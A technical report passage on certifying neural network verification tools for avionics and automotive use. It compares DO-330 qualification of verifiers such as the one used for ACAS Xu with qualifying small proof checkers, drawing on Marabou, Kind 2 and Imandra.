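Formal tools had rarely gone through qualification when NASA's Langley Research Center, encouraged by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, decided to investigate whether it was feasible. NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* describes the study, which Kestrel Technology led from 2014 to 2016 with help from Honeywell and Smart Information Flow Technologies. The team simulated the qualification of Java PathFinder, a model checker, and CodeHawk, an engine for building static analyzers, which examine a program without running it.

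*Formal Assurance Certifiable Tooling Strategy Final Report*, by Bush, Oglesby and colleagues, also assesses the theoretical soundness issues that could affect qualification for three categories of formal tool. A third part investigates how to reduce the risk when several formal tools work in a chain. Many neural network verifiers work this way. One component reads the files, another computes bounds, and an outside MILP solver may resolve the remaining cases.

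NASA published the case study documents for applicants and authorities to use, so a company qualifying a neural network verifier would have worked examples to follow. Because the qualifications were simulated, they are less useful for predicting how an authority would respond to a real application.

A recent precedent is the C compiler CompCert, which achieved qualification at the beginning of 2026 for a computer on the ATR 42/72 regional aircraft, according to the vendor's announcement in Aerospace Innovations' *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* (2026). The vendor says this was the first time that applicants could claim credit from using a compiler for critical avionics software under DO-178C, DO-333 and DO-330. The credit helps show that properties of the source code still hold after compilation, which Airbus had to show separately. But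 CompCert's developers built it around a formal proof that compiled programs behave like their source, so it is not a precedent for relying on tests alone.

### What the operational requirements would state

A fuller draft of the operational requirements for the ACAS Xu project might look like this:

| Subject | Draft requirement | How the company could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | Accepts fully connected ReLU networks with five inputs, five outputs and at most 300 ReLUs, and rejects all others | Submit networks that are too large or contain another kind of layer |
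| Input files | Reads a stated list of ONNX operations, and VNN-LIB properties with a range for each input and a linear condition on the outputs; stops with an error on anything else | Submit damaged and unsupported files |
| Hardware | Runs on one named GPU model with stated driver and library versions | Compare the installation with the list |
| Options | Runs only with one archived configuration file | Change the file and confirm that the program refuses to start |
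| "Violated" | Returns an input in the region, and running the network on it confirms the violation | Replay every counterexample |
| "Unknown" | Returns this verdict after a timeout, a memory failure or an internal error | Cause each of these on purpose |
| Arithmetic | Gives verdicts about one stated way of computing the network | Partly testable |
| "Holds" | Returns this verdict only if no input in the region violates the property | Partly testable |

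The first six rows are easy to write and to test. An existing research verifier may not enforce all of them, but the company can add a short script that checks the files and configuration before the verifier starts.

The row on options matters because some settings may affect soundness. In theory most settings, such as the choice of α and β or the order of splitting, affect only speed, but others may switch to a different algorithm. Schloss Dagstuhl notes that a method can be sound when used one way on one type of problem and unsound when used differently. If the company fixes one configuration, as the Alt-Ergo team did by disabling features, it needs a soundness argument for that configuration only. The tool will then return "unknown" on some problems that another configuration would have solved.

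The row on arithmetic is harder because "the network" can mean three different computations. The first uses exact real numbers, as most published soundness proofs do. The second is the limited-precision computation that ONNX Runtime performs when engineers replay a counterexample. The third is the computation on the aircraft's own computer, which is the one safety depends on. Airbus had a similar problem with ordinary control software, and Souyris and colleagues describe Fluctuat, a tool that computes safe limits on the difference between a program's floating-point result and the exact one.

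The company could deal with small differences by requiring a margin. If the network y = |x| has a maximum output of 1, the property y ≤ 1.5 has a margin of 0.5, so a tiny rounding error cannot make it false, whereas y ≤ 1 has no margin. A "holds" result would then earn credit only if the property is still provable after the company tightens it by a stated amount, which someone would have to justify.

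Tests cannot fully establish the requirement on "holds" answers, and each test needs an expected result, which may not be known beforehand for a large network. The company can make the requirement easier to support by narrowing it. If the document covers only ACAS Xu networks of one shape and a fixed list of properties, a few hundred tests can represent the actual use fairly well. A requirement covering any ReLU network would need far more tests to be equally convincing.

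### Whether the precedents carry over

Tinelli told the Alt-Ergo story partly to argue against qualifying the verifier itself. The major SMT solvers have 100,000 to 250,000 lines of heavily optimized code, and users still find bugs in mature ones. He called the traditional qualification process infeasible for these solvers.

By a rough calculation, qualifying an optimized solver the way Inria qualified Alt-Ergo would take 6,000 to 15,000 tests and 20 to 75 person-months if the work grew in proportion to the code. The team would have to repeat much of that work for each new version. An aircraft program could afford to do this once, but a university group could not. The actual effort would probably be higher, because optimized code does not match its formal description closely enough for anyone to derive the requirements rule by rule.

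Neural network verifiers are better suited to qualification than general SMT solvers in one respect, because the mathematics of bound propagation for ReLU networks consists of a short list of rules. These rules concern the two lines that bound a ReLU, ReLUs whose input cannot change sign, the extra term for a split, the worst case over a box of inputs, and the condition that the split regions cover the original one. A team could write a requirement and a set of tests for each rule, as Inria did.

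The code that carries out these rules is harder to review. Leading verifiers depend on heuristics that choose what to split next and on GPU libraries that other organizations wrote. A verifier's developers cannot review all the code in those libraries, whereas Alt-Ergo's developers could review all of their own code.

Supporters of qualification reply that TQL-5 assesses how the tool behaves when engineers use it, and does not require anyone to review the code. Tinelli lists what a user has to trust in a model checker, including its algorithms, their implementation, external libraries, the compiler, the machine, and the reading of input and output. A test on the installed program exercises all of these together. If a wrong number from a GPU library changes the verdict, the test fails, and the engineers do not need to know where the error came from.

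The reply is correct about the standard and answers the objection about size, but it is less convincing as a reason to trust the verdict. A small test problem may need only a few splits, while a hard one can fill the GPU's memory with tens of thousands of regions and run parts of the program that the small test never reached. The company most wants the verifier for these hard problems, and it is least likely to know their answers in advance. The test suite should therefore include large problems built to have known answers, including false properties with very few counterexamples. Under TQL-5, the company decides whether to do this, and it is up to the authority to notice if it has not.

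Qualifying an existing verifier at TQL-5 is still a reasonable plan for a company that keeps all its other tests. Most of the operational requirements are easy to test, and the company needs no data from the verifier's developer. However, Schloss Dagstuhl considers it unrealistic to expect avionics developers to construct a soundness argument without experts in the field, so the company would probably end up hiring one of the researchers who built the verifier.

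The argument also works better for aircraft than for cars. The seminar participants found that schemes that might otherwise be less strict, such as the automotive one, can impose stronger qualification requirements because they do not specifically address formal methods. A car company at TCL3 has no equivalent of DO-333 to cite on what counts as a sound method.

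## The case for checking proof certificates

A company that qualifies a verifier at TQL-5 tests it on sample problems, then relies on it for other problems that may be much harder. With proof certificates, the company has evidence for each verdict and qualifies only the small proof checker that checks the certificates. If a bug makes the verifier wrongly return "holds", the checker should reject the certificate, and the company treats the result as "unknown".

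Komendantskaya's *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) states that certificate checking works only if the checker is significantly simpler than the verifier and has strong guarantees of its own. Checkers are simpler because they do not search. A verifier must decide which neurons to split and how to tune its bounds, while a checker only follows the decisions the verifier recorded.

Certificates also make the verifier's origin less important. Ladner and colleagues report that vibecheck, which a Stony Brook University team created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, took second place at VNN-COMP 2026. An assessor might not want to review that code, but could still accept a verdict from such a program if a trusted checker had accepted its certificate.

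### Farkas' lemma and the worked network

A property holds if the constraints that describe a counterexample have no solution. For the worked network y = h₁ + h₂ and the property y ≤ 1.5, a counterexample would have to satisfy all of these:

(x + 1)/2 − h₁ ≥ 0
(1 − x)/2 − h₂ ≥ 0
h₁ + h₂ − y = 0
y − 1.5 ≥ 0

The first two lines are the upper bounds on the neurons, the third is the network's output, and the fourth is the violation.

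Suppose we multiply the left-hand side of each constraint in such a system by a number and add the results. The multiplier must be zero or positive for an inequality and can be any number for an equation. By Farkas' lemma, the system has no solution exactly when some choice of multipliers makes all the variables cancel and leaves a negative number.

Here every multiplier can be 1. The bounds on h₁ and h₂ then give y ≤ 1, which contradicts y ≥ 1.5. In the sum, x, h₁, h₂ and y cancel, leaving 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. A solution would make every term zero or positive, so their sum could not be −0.5. The certificate is the list of multipliers (1, 1, 1, 1).

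The checker needs only the easy half of the lemma, which is that suitable multipliers prove a linear system has no solution. The harder half guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever the system has no solution, so the verifier can certify any true result it reaches.

The checker would also catch the faulty program that dropped the constant from its upper lines and returned "holds" for the false property y ≤ 0.8. If that program submitted the same four multipliers, the checker would use the correct lines, get a sum of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, and reject the certificate because the sum is not negative. No other multipliers would work either, because the constraints have a solution at x = 1.

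Rounding in the verifier does little harm if the checker calculates exactly. Suppose the verifier stores 0.999 as the first multiplier. The variables no longer cancel fully, and the sum becomes −0.5005 − 0.0005x + 0.001h₁. But x is at least −1 and h₁ is at most 1, so the sum is at most −0.499, which is still negative. Slightly wrong multipliers can make the checker reject a true property that has almost no margin, but they cannot make it accept a false one.

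### Proof trees in Marabou

Branch and bound proves each region separately, so it needs more than one list of multipliers. In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) added certificates to Marabou, a verifier that, like Reluplex, extends the simplex method for linear programming. They knew of no earlier verifier that could produce such proofs.

The certificate is a tree that mirrors the verifier's search. Each ReLU split creates two branches, and each leaf holds multipliers showing that the constraints on that branch contradict each other. If every leaf has a contradiction and the branches cover every case, the original problem has no solution.

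In the worked network, suppose the verifier splits h₁ and does not use the upper lines. In the inactive case, h₁ is 0. Since h₂ never exceeds 1 in the region, y is at most 1, which contradicts y ≥ 1.5. In the active case, h₁ equals x and x is at least 0. The starting limits h₁ ≤ 1 and h₂ ≤ 1 give only y ≤ 2, which does not yet contradict y ≥ 1.5.

To finish this leaf, the verifier must derive that h₂ is 0 because its input, −x, can no longer be positive. This step depends on how a ReLU behaves and does not follow from the linear constraints alone, so Marabou records it in the tree as a lemma. The lemma contains the new limit (h₂ ≤ 0), the name of the rule that produced it, and multipliers that prove the limit it started from (−x ≤ 0). The new limit then becomes a constraint in that branch, where y is again at most 1. Some other ReLU steps do follow from linear constraints, and Marabou proves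 those with multipliers alone.

Collecting the multipliers takes little work, because the simplex method adds multiples of equations to one another and the program can record the multiples as it goes. Saving a proof for every improved limit would take too much memory, because one run can improve limits many thousands of times. Isac and colleagues store only two lists of multipliers for each variable, justifying its current upper and lower limits, and overwrite each list when its limit improves.

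The checker then goes through the tree and confirms that:

- the constraints at the root match the problem;
- the two branches at each split are the two cases of a ReLU that is really in the network;
- each lemma uses a rule from a list fixed in advance;
- the multipliers at each leaf give a contradiction.

It needs no division, which makes its arithmetic more stable.

Isac and colleagues tested proof production and checking in Marabou on the 45 ACAS Xu networks, with four properties each. Marabou returned "holds" for 113 of the 180 problems, and the proofs for those problems had more than 1.46 million leaves in total. The checker rejected 77 leaves, about one in 19,000, and accepted every leaf for 97 of the 113 problems. Producing proofs added 5.7% to Marabou's running time on average, and checking a proof took 66.5% less time than solving the problem.

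The 77 rejections came from errors in the certificates, not in the verdicts. Isac and colleagues gave each rejected leaf to cvc5, an SMT solver that calculates more precisely, and it proved every one in under 20 seconds. An assessor could not simply accept that repair, because cvc5 is itself a large program that the company would have to justify. Isac and colleagues suggest having the SMT solver produce a proof too and inserting it in the tree. Until someone does that, the company could treat the other 16 problems as "unknown".

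The 5.7% figure probably understates the overhead in practice. Isac and colleagues turned off the parts of Marabou that could not yet produce proofs, so the test compared proof production with a slower verifier than usual. They also left on preprocessing, which simplifies the problem before proof production starts, so the checker could miss a mistake made at that step.

### Recording only the splits

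Marabou is not among the fastest verifiers, and its proof format depends on the simplex method. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, NeurIPS 2025) describes a format intended for many verifiers. Most leading tools use branch and bound on the states of neurons, so the format records only the splits. A proof lists the leaves of the search tree, each a set of conditions such as "neuron 4 active, neuron 2 inactive", and contains no multipliers.

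The checker has to find the contradictions itself. For each leaf, it builds a MILP from the network, the input region, the negated property and the recorded neuron states, then uses Gurobi to check whether a solution exists. The checker has about 800 lines of Python, while α,β-CROWN and the verifier NeuralSAT have about 20,000 each.

Duong and colleagues modified both verifiers to write proofs in this format. They tested 400 robustness problems on 16 image classifiers with up to 3,920 neurons or 1.7 million parameters. A problem counted as solved only if verification, proof production and checking all finished within 1,000 seconds.

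| Problems solved | Marabou and its checker | NeuralSAT and the new checker |
|---|---|---|
| 200 on fully connected networks | 69 | 186 |
| 200 on convolutional networks | 1 | 177 |
| All 400 | 70 | 363 |

The table compares whole pipelines, so it does not show that the new checker is faster than Marabou's. Marabou's checker does only simple arithmetic, and in the timing tests described below it took hundredths of a second. Most of the difference probably comes from Marabou's slower verification.

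The tests show that the format works with GPU verifiers. Across different settings, NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN verified between 337 and 400 of the problems, and the checker accepted between 93.7% and 99.4% of the resulting proofs. NeuralSAT's proofs averaged 95 leaves with about 600 undecided neurons in each MILP, while α,β-CROWN's averaged 230 leaves with about 410.

The main drawback of leaving out the multipliers is that Gurobi has to handle these undecided neurons at every leaf, so the checker repeats some of the verifier's work. Duong and colleagues reduced this repetition in two ways. The checker first looks for neurons that cannot change state anywhere in the input region and removes their integer variables. After it settles a leaf, it tries to prove the parent node directly, and if that succeeds, it skips the sibling. Together, these techniques raised the number of solved problems by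 46%.

The other drawback is that the checker must trust Gurobi. Duong and colleagues argue that a checker may assume a few external tools are correct, and that running several solvers would guard against errors in one. But Gurobi is a large commercial program, and trusting it is far harder to justify than trusting the checker's 800 lines of Python. Their evidence that the checker's code is correct is also limited. They used CrossHair, a tool that explores a program's possible execution paths, on a simplified version of about 100 lines that assumed Gurobi was correct. CrossHair confirmed 58 paths before it reached its time limit.

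Marabou's certificates are stronger evidence for an assessor than those in the format from Duong and colleagues, because rechecking Marabou's takes only multiplication and addition. The Duong format is easier to add to a fast verifier.

The ACAS Xu company has another reason to prefer Marabou, which is that the new format is designed for proofs that split neurons, not input ranges. Duong and colleagues left ACAS Xu out of their tests because its networks have so few inputs that verifiers do not need to split neurons to solve them.

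### Smaller proofs

Certificates can become very large. Marabou's format stores many lemmas that the final contradiction may not depend on, which uses memory in the verifier and slows the checker. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) presents algorithms that shrink such proofs. The best one made them 37% to 82% smaller on average and cut checking time by 30% to 88%.

Elboher and colleagues try to reduce proof size by proving a property of a smaller network. Some verifiers merge neurons to obtain a simpler "abstract" network that is safe to use in place of the original. For example, if the abstract network's output is never lower than the original's, an upper limit proved for the abstract network also applies to the original. The proof must show that the property holds for the abstract network, which an existing proof-producing verifier can do, and that the abstract network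 bounds the original. If the proof fails because the abstract network is too crude, the method refines that network and tries again.

Elboher and colleagues describe this as work in progress. It addresses a weakness of proof production, which normally requires a verifier to switch off optimizations like this one.

### Checkers with proofs of their own

Marabou's checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic, so it could have bugs and rounding errors too. A company could test it like any other tool, and its simplicity would help. Researchers have gone further and proved a checker correct.

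Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, rewrote the checker in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. Programmers can therefore prove theorems about the same code they run. Imandra also calculates with exact numbers of any length. On ACAS Xu proofs, the new checker was about 150 times slower than the C++ version but finished every example in under 40 minutes. The correctness proof was unfinished and covered only some facts about linear algebra that the checker relies on.

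The 2024 preprint *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* certified the core of the checker. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues proved in the version published in 2025, *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, that if the checker accepts a tree, the constraints at its root have no solution.

The proof is by induction on the tree. At a leaf, the multipliers rule out a solution. This step needed only the easy half of Farkas' lemma and took nearly 200 lines. At a split, any solution of the parent problem must satisfy at least one of the two branches, because a ReLU is always either active or inactive. So if neither branch has a solution, neither does the parent. Repeating this argument up the tree shows that the root problem has no solution.

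They compared the checkers on two sets of problems that Marabou had solved, a model that predicts vehicle collisions and a robot controller:

| Average time per problem | Vehicle collisions (137 ReLUs) | Robot controller (32 ReLUs) |
|---|---|---|
| Marabou solves the problem | 5.40 seconds | 5.62 seconds |
| C++ checker | 0.003 seconds | 0.03 seconds |
| Imandra checker | 24.64 seconds | 26.72 seconds |

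Both checkers accepted all 456 proofs in the comparison. The Imandra checker took more than four times as long as Marabou took to find the proof, and hundreds to thousands of times as long as the C++ checker. Desmartin and colleagues suspect the Imandra checker is slow because it uses exact arithmetic and simple lists, which are easy to reason about but slow for data that is mostly zeros. A few extra seconds would hardly matter to a certification project, which might verify a few hundred properties once per release. The delay could matter for larger networks, and these tests left out 50 proofs of 5 megabytes or more.

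Another important gap is that the correctness proof does not yet cover the ReLU lemmas, such as the step to h₂ ≤ 0 in the worked example. The checker can process them, but nobody has proved that part sound, and they were turned off in the tests. Without lemmas, the verifier can usually split more neurons instead. In the worked example it would split h₂ in the active branch, giving the tree three leaves instead of two. On larger networks the number of extra splits grows quickly, and Desmartin and colleagues consider the lemmas essential for scaling.

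The theorem also takes the constraints at the root as given, so it does not show that they describe the network in the ONNX file or the property the engineers meant. Desmartin and colleagues plan to connect the checker to Vehicle, a language for writing network specifications. For now, the company would need separate evidence that the translation into constraints is right.

Imandra was a convenient choice, but Desmartin and colleagues expect that the same work would be possible in other proof assistants, including Lean, Rocq and Isabelle. Farkas' lemma, the mathematical core of the checker, already has machine-checked proofs in Rocq's Mathematical Components library and in Isabelle's Archive of Formal Proofs. The remaining work would mostly be the argument about splits and the ReLU rules.

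*TorchLean* (2026) describes a Lean checker for a different kind of certificate. The paper defines in Lean what a network computes and proves that several simple forms of bound propagation are sound for that definition. An external solver can calculate tighter bounds and export them, and a small Lean program checks them against the same definition. Rewriting all of α,β-CROWN in Lean was still under way.

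Exact fractions can also provide this guarantee. In *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025), the verifier may use any solver but must export its multipliers as fractions, which a checker processes without rounding. The certificates cover intermediate bounds and learned constraints as well as final contradictions, so a verifier could record most of its reasoning this way. According to *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025), the time to check one set of multipliers grows in proportion to the number of nonzero entries in the constraints and the length of the fractions. Checking one leaf is therefore fast, and the total checking time depends mainly on the number of leaves.

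### Where certificates fall short

The number of leaves is also the hardest limit to remove, because a better format is unlikely to prevent it from growing exponentially in the worst case. Isac and colleagues explain that if every "holds" verdict had a short proof, as every "violated" verdict has a short counterexample, NP would equal coNP, which most computer scientists doubt. In practice, many trees are manageable. Most proofs in the tests by Duong and colleagues had fewer than 2,000 leaves, but the largest had more than 10,000.

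Farkas certificates also pose a storage problem for GPU verifiers. Bound propagation already calculates suitable multipliers, which are the coefficients it places in front of each line as it substitutes backwards. But the verifier would have to save them for every region it settles. For a network with 4,000 neurons, 50,000 settled regions would need about 200 million numbers, even at one number per neuron.

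The upper line for a neuron also depends on its limits l and u. In the worked network these come directly from the input range, but deeper in a network each limit must be calculated and needs its own certificate. A verifier that calculates the limits once and reuses them in every region needs to certify them only once. Recalculating them after each split gives tighter bounds but a much larger proof. Recording only the splits avoids storing these certificates, which is why Duong and colleagues could adapt α,β-CROWN, but it moves the work to the checker and its solver.

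Proof checking does not yet support many kinds of network. The checker from Duong and colleagues accepts fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks but not residual networks, in which some connections skip layers. They call this an engineering limitation. Marabou's proofs could extend fairly easily to other piecewise linear functions, such as the maximum. Curved functions like the sigmoid are harder, because the verifier has to approximate them and Marabou does not produce proofs for those approximations. According to Komendantskaya, newer verifiers that offer probabilistic guarantees have no certificates.

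ACAS Xu falls within these limits. Its networks are small and have no unusual layers, and Marabou's C++ checker has already accepted Marabou's proofs in full for 97 problems. For such a system, certificates give better evidence than testing the verifier does, but the verifier runs more slowly and some results remain "unknown". A company with a large neural network that processes camera images would find certificates much harder to use.

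Ladner and colleagues name mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal for VNN-COMP, but that goal is still far off. The main track in 2026 included vision transformers, networks with sigmoids and an image classifier with 138 million parameters, about 80 times as many as the largest network that Duong and colleagues tested.

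## Precedents for qualifying a checker instead of a verifier

Aviation applicants already use qualified tools to check the output of unqualified ones, and DO-330 covers the practice in FAQ D.7. The closest precedent for a neural network verifier is a study of the model checker Kind 2. Rockwell Collins and the University of Iowa carried it out for NASA between 2014 and 2016, alongside the Kestrel study.

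### FAQ D.7 and common causes of error

A tool needs no qualification if somebody verifies its output. For tools that could miss an error, the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020) adds that the verification must be independent and must confirm the activity that the tool eliminates, reduces or automates. The forum is a user group of the standards bodies RTCA and EUROCAE, and its papers are not official guidance.

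The condition is important for proof certificates. The verifier's activity is to show that the ACAS Xu network satisfies Property 3. A checker that confirms only the arithmetic in a certificate does not confirm that activity, because the verifier might have started from the wrong constraints. The checker or another trusted step must also compare those constraints with the network and the property.

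FAQ D.7 gives guidelines for doing the verification with a qualified tool. According to Pothon, applicants have used this approach successfully with code generators that write configuration files and databases, because they could define the full content of a correct file in advance. For source code generated from a design model, they usually need several tools and manual reviews. A certificate resembles a database more than source code. It can be huge but contains only a few kinds of entry, and a short list of rules determines whether it is valid.

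The FAQ also requires the two tools to avoid common causes of error, and it describes two ways to do so, without excluding others. One is to develop the tools independently, with separate staff and separate development processes, although both teams may work for the same organization. Showing this independence can take more development records than qualification normally needs. The other is to use a different technical approach in each tool, which the FAQ compares to solving an algebraic equation by one method and checking the answer by another. Certificates fit that comparison well, since the verifier searches for multipliers and the checker only multiplies and adds.

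Pothon's own reading is stricter. He argues that dissimilar tools cannot share code such as libraries, and that two tools written in the same language may not qualify as dissimilar because they depend on the same compiler or interpreter. On that reading, each of the existing checkers for neural networks raises a question:

- Marabou's C++ checker belongs to the same program as the verifier.
- The Imandra checker uses another language and exact arithmetic, but Isac worked on both it and Marabou's proof production, so an assessor could ask how separate the teams were.
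- The checker from Duong and colleagues relies on Gurobi. If the verifier also used Gurobi, one bug in the solver could produce a false "holds" and then confirm it.

### The Kind 2 study

Kind 2 analyzes programs in Lustre, a language for controllers that compute new outputs at every time step. It tries to prove that a property holds at every step by running several proof methods in parallel and passing logical questions to an SMT solver.

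*Formal Methods Tool Qualification* (Wagner, Cofer and colleagues, 2017) reports on the whole project, which included two case studies. In one, the team produced a qualification package for Kind 2 itself. According to *Bit-Precise Conformance Testing of Simulink Model Checkers* (2026), the package includes test cases based on the features of the Lustre language. In the other case study, the team investigated whether they could qualify a small proof checker instead of Kind 2.

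Mebsout and Tinelli, in *Proof Certificates for SMT-based Model Checkers for Infinite-state Systems*, explain the certificates with a small program that has two inputs, a and b, and one output, c. The output starts at 1, and at each later step it is the larger of its previous value and a + b. The property is that c is positive whenever a and b both are.

The property holds by induction. It is true at the first step because c is 1, and at any later step c is at least a + b, which is positive if both inputs are.

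Other properties need an extra fact, or need the proof to look back over several steps. A Kind 2 certificate therefore consists of a number k and a formula φ, and anyone who wants to check it has to confirm that:

- φ holds at each of the first k steps;
- whenever φ holds at k steps in a row, it also holds at the next one;
- φ implies the property.

The SMT solver CVC4 confirms these points and writes a proof of each. The LFSC checker then checks the proofs, so the user does not have to trust Kind 2 or CVC4. The checker had about 3,500 lines of C++ when Tinelli described it in 2015. Mebsout and Tinelli later counted 5,300 lines, plus 444 lines of proof rules.

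#### The certificate for the translation

Kind 2 first translates the Lustre program into logical formulas and simplifies them. A mistake at this stage would give a valid proof about the wrong program. Mebsout and Tinelli ruled out proving the translator correct because they would have to redo the proof after each change.

The team checked Kind 2's translation against a second one from JKind, Rockwell Collins's own Lustre model checker. JKind is written in Java and Kind 2 in OCaml. The team combined the two translations into one system that gives both the same inputs, and Kind 2 had to prove that the translations always agree on whether the property is true. That proof gets its own certificate, which goes through the same checker.

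The comparison covers only the property, because two correct translations may differ elsewhere in harmless ways. It would miss a mistake that both translators make, and Mebsout and Tinelli list the absence of identical defects as one of the things a user must trust. JKind and Kind 2 are not fully independent, because JKind's design was inspired by Kind, the predecessor of Kind 2.

#### How long checking took

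Tinelli's early results show that checking a certificate can take longer than finding the proof. The checking time is how long an SMT solver needed to check the certificate, before any LFSC proof.

| Model | k | Kind 2 proves the property | Kind 2 generates the certificate | SMT solver checks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot flying, small version | 1 | 14 s | 0.2 s | 0.2 s |
| WBS | 26 | 806 s | 866 s | 2,036 s |
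| Leader selection | 41 | 1,247 s | 1,026 s | 4,049 s |
| Pilot flying, large version | 52 | 3,342 s | 5,581 s | 10,628 s |

The large models were slow partly because the work of checking the first k steps grows with the square of k. Mebsout and Tinelli then added a stage that looks for a smaller k and removes unnecessary parts of φ. In one case it reduced k from 36 to 2, and in another it removed 236 of 243 supporting facts.

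The later tests used only problems that Kind 2 could prove within five minutes. About 80% of these yielded a checked proof, and 60% did when the translation was included. The whole process took less than ten times as long as proving the property alone. Most failures happened because CVC4 could not yet produce proofs for everything it did.

CVC4's gaps also affected some of the proofs that passed. Where it could not justify a step, it used a rule called trust_f, which can derive any formula, true or false. Mebsout and Tinelli expected to phase the rule out, but proofs still contain "trust" steps by default, according to *Proof Certificates* in Kind 2's current documentation. An option makes these gaps smaller but probably more numerous, and makes the proofs orders of magnitude larger.

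A company that qualified such a checker would need an operational requirement that the checker reject any certificate with an unproved step. Otherwise the checker could accept a false "holds" result while working as specified. Marabou's format offers fewer opportunities for unproved steps, because a leaf needs only multipliers and every lemma must use a rule from a fixed list.

#### What the team concluded

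The team concluded that it was feasible to check Kind 2's output independently instead of qualifying Kind 2. Mebsout and Tinelli considered the performance "already rather good", given how many of the problems were non-trivial. Tinelli was more cautious in his talk, where he said that certificates can supplement traditional qualification and partially address some DO-330 objectives.

As a precedent for approval, the study has the same weakness as Kestrel's, because NASA describes the qualification of Kind 2 as simulated.

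### What a checker leaves to be trusted

Tinelli listed nine things that a user of an ordinary model checker has to trust, and five that remain when the model checker produces certificates. Applied to the ACAS Xu company and a checker like Marabou's, the five are:

| What remains | What has to be true | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The logic | Valid multipliers rule out a counterexample, and the two cases of a ReLU cover every possibility | A mathematical proof, which Desmartin and colleagues have checked by machine except for the ReLU lemmas |
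| The model | The network file describes the network on the aircraft, and the property file expresses what the engineers meant | Reviews, and tests on the aircraft's computer |
| The certificate | The constraints at the root of the proof follow from those two files | An independent second translation |
| The checker | The program is sound, correctly written, correctly compiled and correctly run | Tests, or a proof about the code plus tests of the compiled program |
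| Input and output | The checker reads the whole certificate, and the company links each result to the right files | Tests with damaged and mismatched files |

Users of a checker that has been proved correct still have to trust its compilation. *Industrial-Strength Formally Certified SAT Solving* (2009) describes a checker for SAT solvers, which solve problems in pure true-or-false logic. Its developers proved the checker correct in the proof assistant Coq, automatically extracted an OCaml program from the proof, and compiled that program into an executable. An error in the extraction or the OCaml compiler could still make the executable give a wrong answer.

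Whether DO-330 requires evidence about the compiler depends on the checker's TQL. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Qualification of Tools Used to Develop or Verify a Software Tool* (2017) explains that when a tool is at TQL-1 to TQL-4, the tools used to build or verify it may need qualification if nobody verifies their output. For a checker at TQL-4, the company could verify the compiler's output by testing the compiled checker thoroughly. If the company used a proof in Imandra in place of some required verification of the checker, Imandra would need qualification at TQL-5, because it could miss an error in the checker. For a checker at TQL-5, neither the compiler nor Imandra needs qualification.

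### Classifying the checker

In aviation, a checker used for the same credit as a verifier needs the same TQL. Pothon's analysis of code generators supports this. The tools that check an unqualified generator fall under criterion 3 if the company claims credit only for verifying the generator's output, and under criterion 2 if it also uses the result to drop another process. For ACAS Xu, the checker would need TQL-5, or TQL-4 if the company uses its result to drop tests at software level A or B.

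Pothon warns that checking an unqualified code generator's output earns less credit than qualifying the generator, because qualifying a generator can include work equivalent to testing the code it writes. His warning should not apply to a proof checker in the same way, since qualifying a verifier never involved testing the aircraft's software.

Certificates therefore do not lower the qualification level, but they change the effort needed to meet it and how convincing the evidence is. TQL-5 has only 14 objectives, compared with 76 at TQL-1, so the paperwork for a checker would be about the same as for a verifier. The tests would be better, because the company can create certificates that it knows are invalid by deleting a branch, changing a multiplier so that the variables no longer cancel, or attaching a certificate to the wrong network. Small tests are also more representative of a checker's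 real work, because checking a large certificate only repeats the same few operations more often.

The saving is larger at TQL-4, because the extra documents for that level are manageable for a small program that does only arithmetic. The checker from Duong and colleagues is also small, but its reliance on Gurobi removes much of this advantage.

Under ISO 26262, reliable checking could put the verifier at TD1 and so at TCL1, which requires no qualification. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021), which applied the standard to the model checker NuSMV, states that a tool needs qualification if other steps do not detect its safety-critical failures "systematically and comprehensively". For TD1, the company would have to run the checker on every "holds" verdict it uses, treat every rejection as "unknown", and make sure the checker compares the constraints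 with the original files.

The checker also has to be classified. It is TI2 because accepting an invalid certificate could hide a fault, and TD3 because no later step is likely to catch the error, which makes it TCL3. The checker therefore needs qualification instead of the verifier, but it is easier to validate. For ASIL C and D, a company could also develop a new checker according to a safety standard. The NuSMV project qualified its tool by running a set of test cases, and the qualification covered the control program that started the checks. A company would similarly have to include any script that passes certificates to the checker and records the results.

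An accepted certificate still has to count as evidence for a particular objective. *ESBMC* describes this as an open problem for software verification, because no one has formally defined how proof certificates map to the kinds of evidence each standard recognizes. Until such a mapping exists, the company would have to argue the connection itself. In aviation, it would do this as part of its Plan for Software Aspects of Certification.

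None of these precedents shows an authority accepting a checked proof about a neural network. The successes Pothon reports involved configuration files and databases, and the Kind 2 study was simulated and concerned ordinary control software. An applicant relying on them would be arguing by analogy.

### Does the checker only move the question?

A company that relies on a checker doesn't need to show that the verifier reasoned correctly, but it still has to show that the tools read the network file correctly. Suppose a layer has as many inputs as neurons, and the file stores its table of weights by row. If the verifier and the checker both read the table by column, the certificate would be valid, but for a different network from the one in the file.

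A qualified verifier has the same problem, since it reads the same file. Qualifying the checker instead does not add this risk, and it removes the risk of errors in the search.

The question about the file is also easier to answer than the one it replaces. Tests can miss the rare inputs that violate a property the verifier wrongly reports as holding, but swapping the rows and columns of a weight table changes the output for almost every input. The company can expect to find a mistake of that kind by comparing outputs calculated from the checker's constraints with those of ONNX Runtime at a few hundred random points. It needs to do this only once for each network file, however many properties it proves.

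The company could also use two independent translators, as the Kind 2 team did. For a fully connected ReLU network, the translation is mainly a list of weights and constants, so a simple program could compare the two lists number by number. This stops working if one tool simplifies the network first, for example by merging layers. The company would then have to prove that two different networks are equivalent, which is another verification problem and may be harder than the original.

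These replies depend on the checker getting its constraints from the original file through code that the verifier does not share. If Marabou supplies the constraints that the Imandra checker takes as given, the company still has to trust Marabou's file reader and preprocessing, and would need to qualify them or check their output separately.

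## The case for verifiers built for certification

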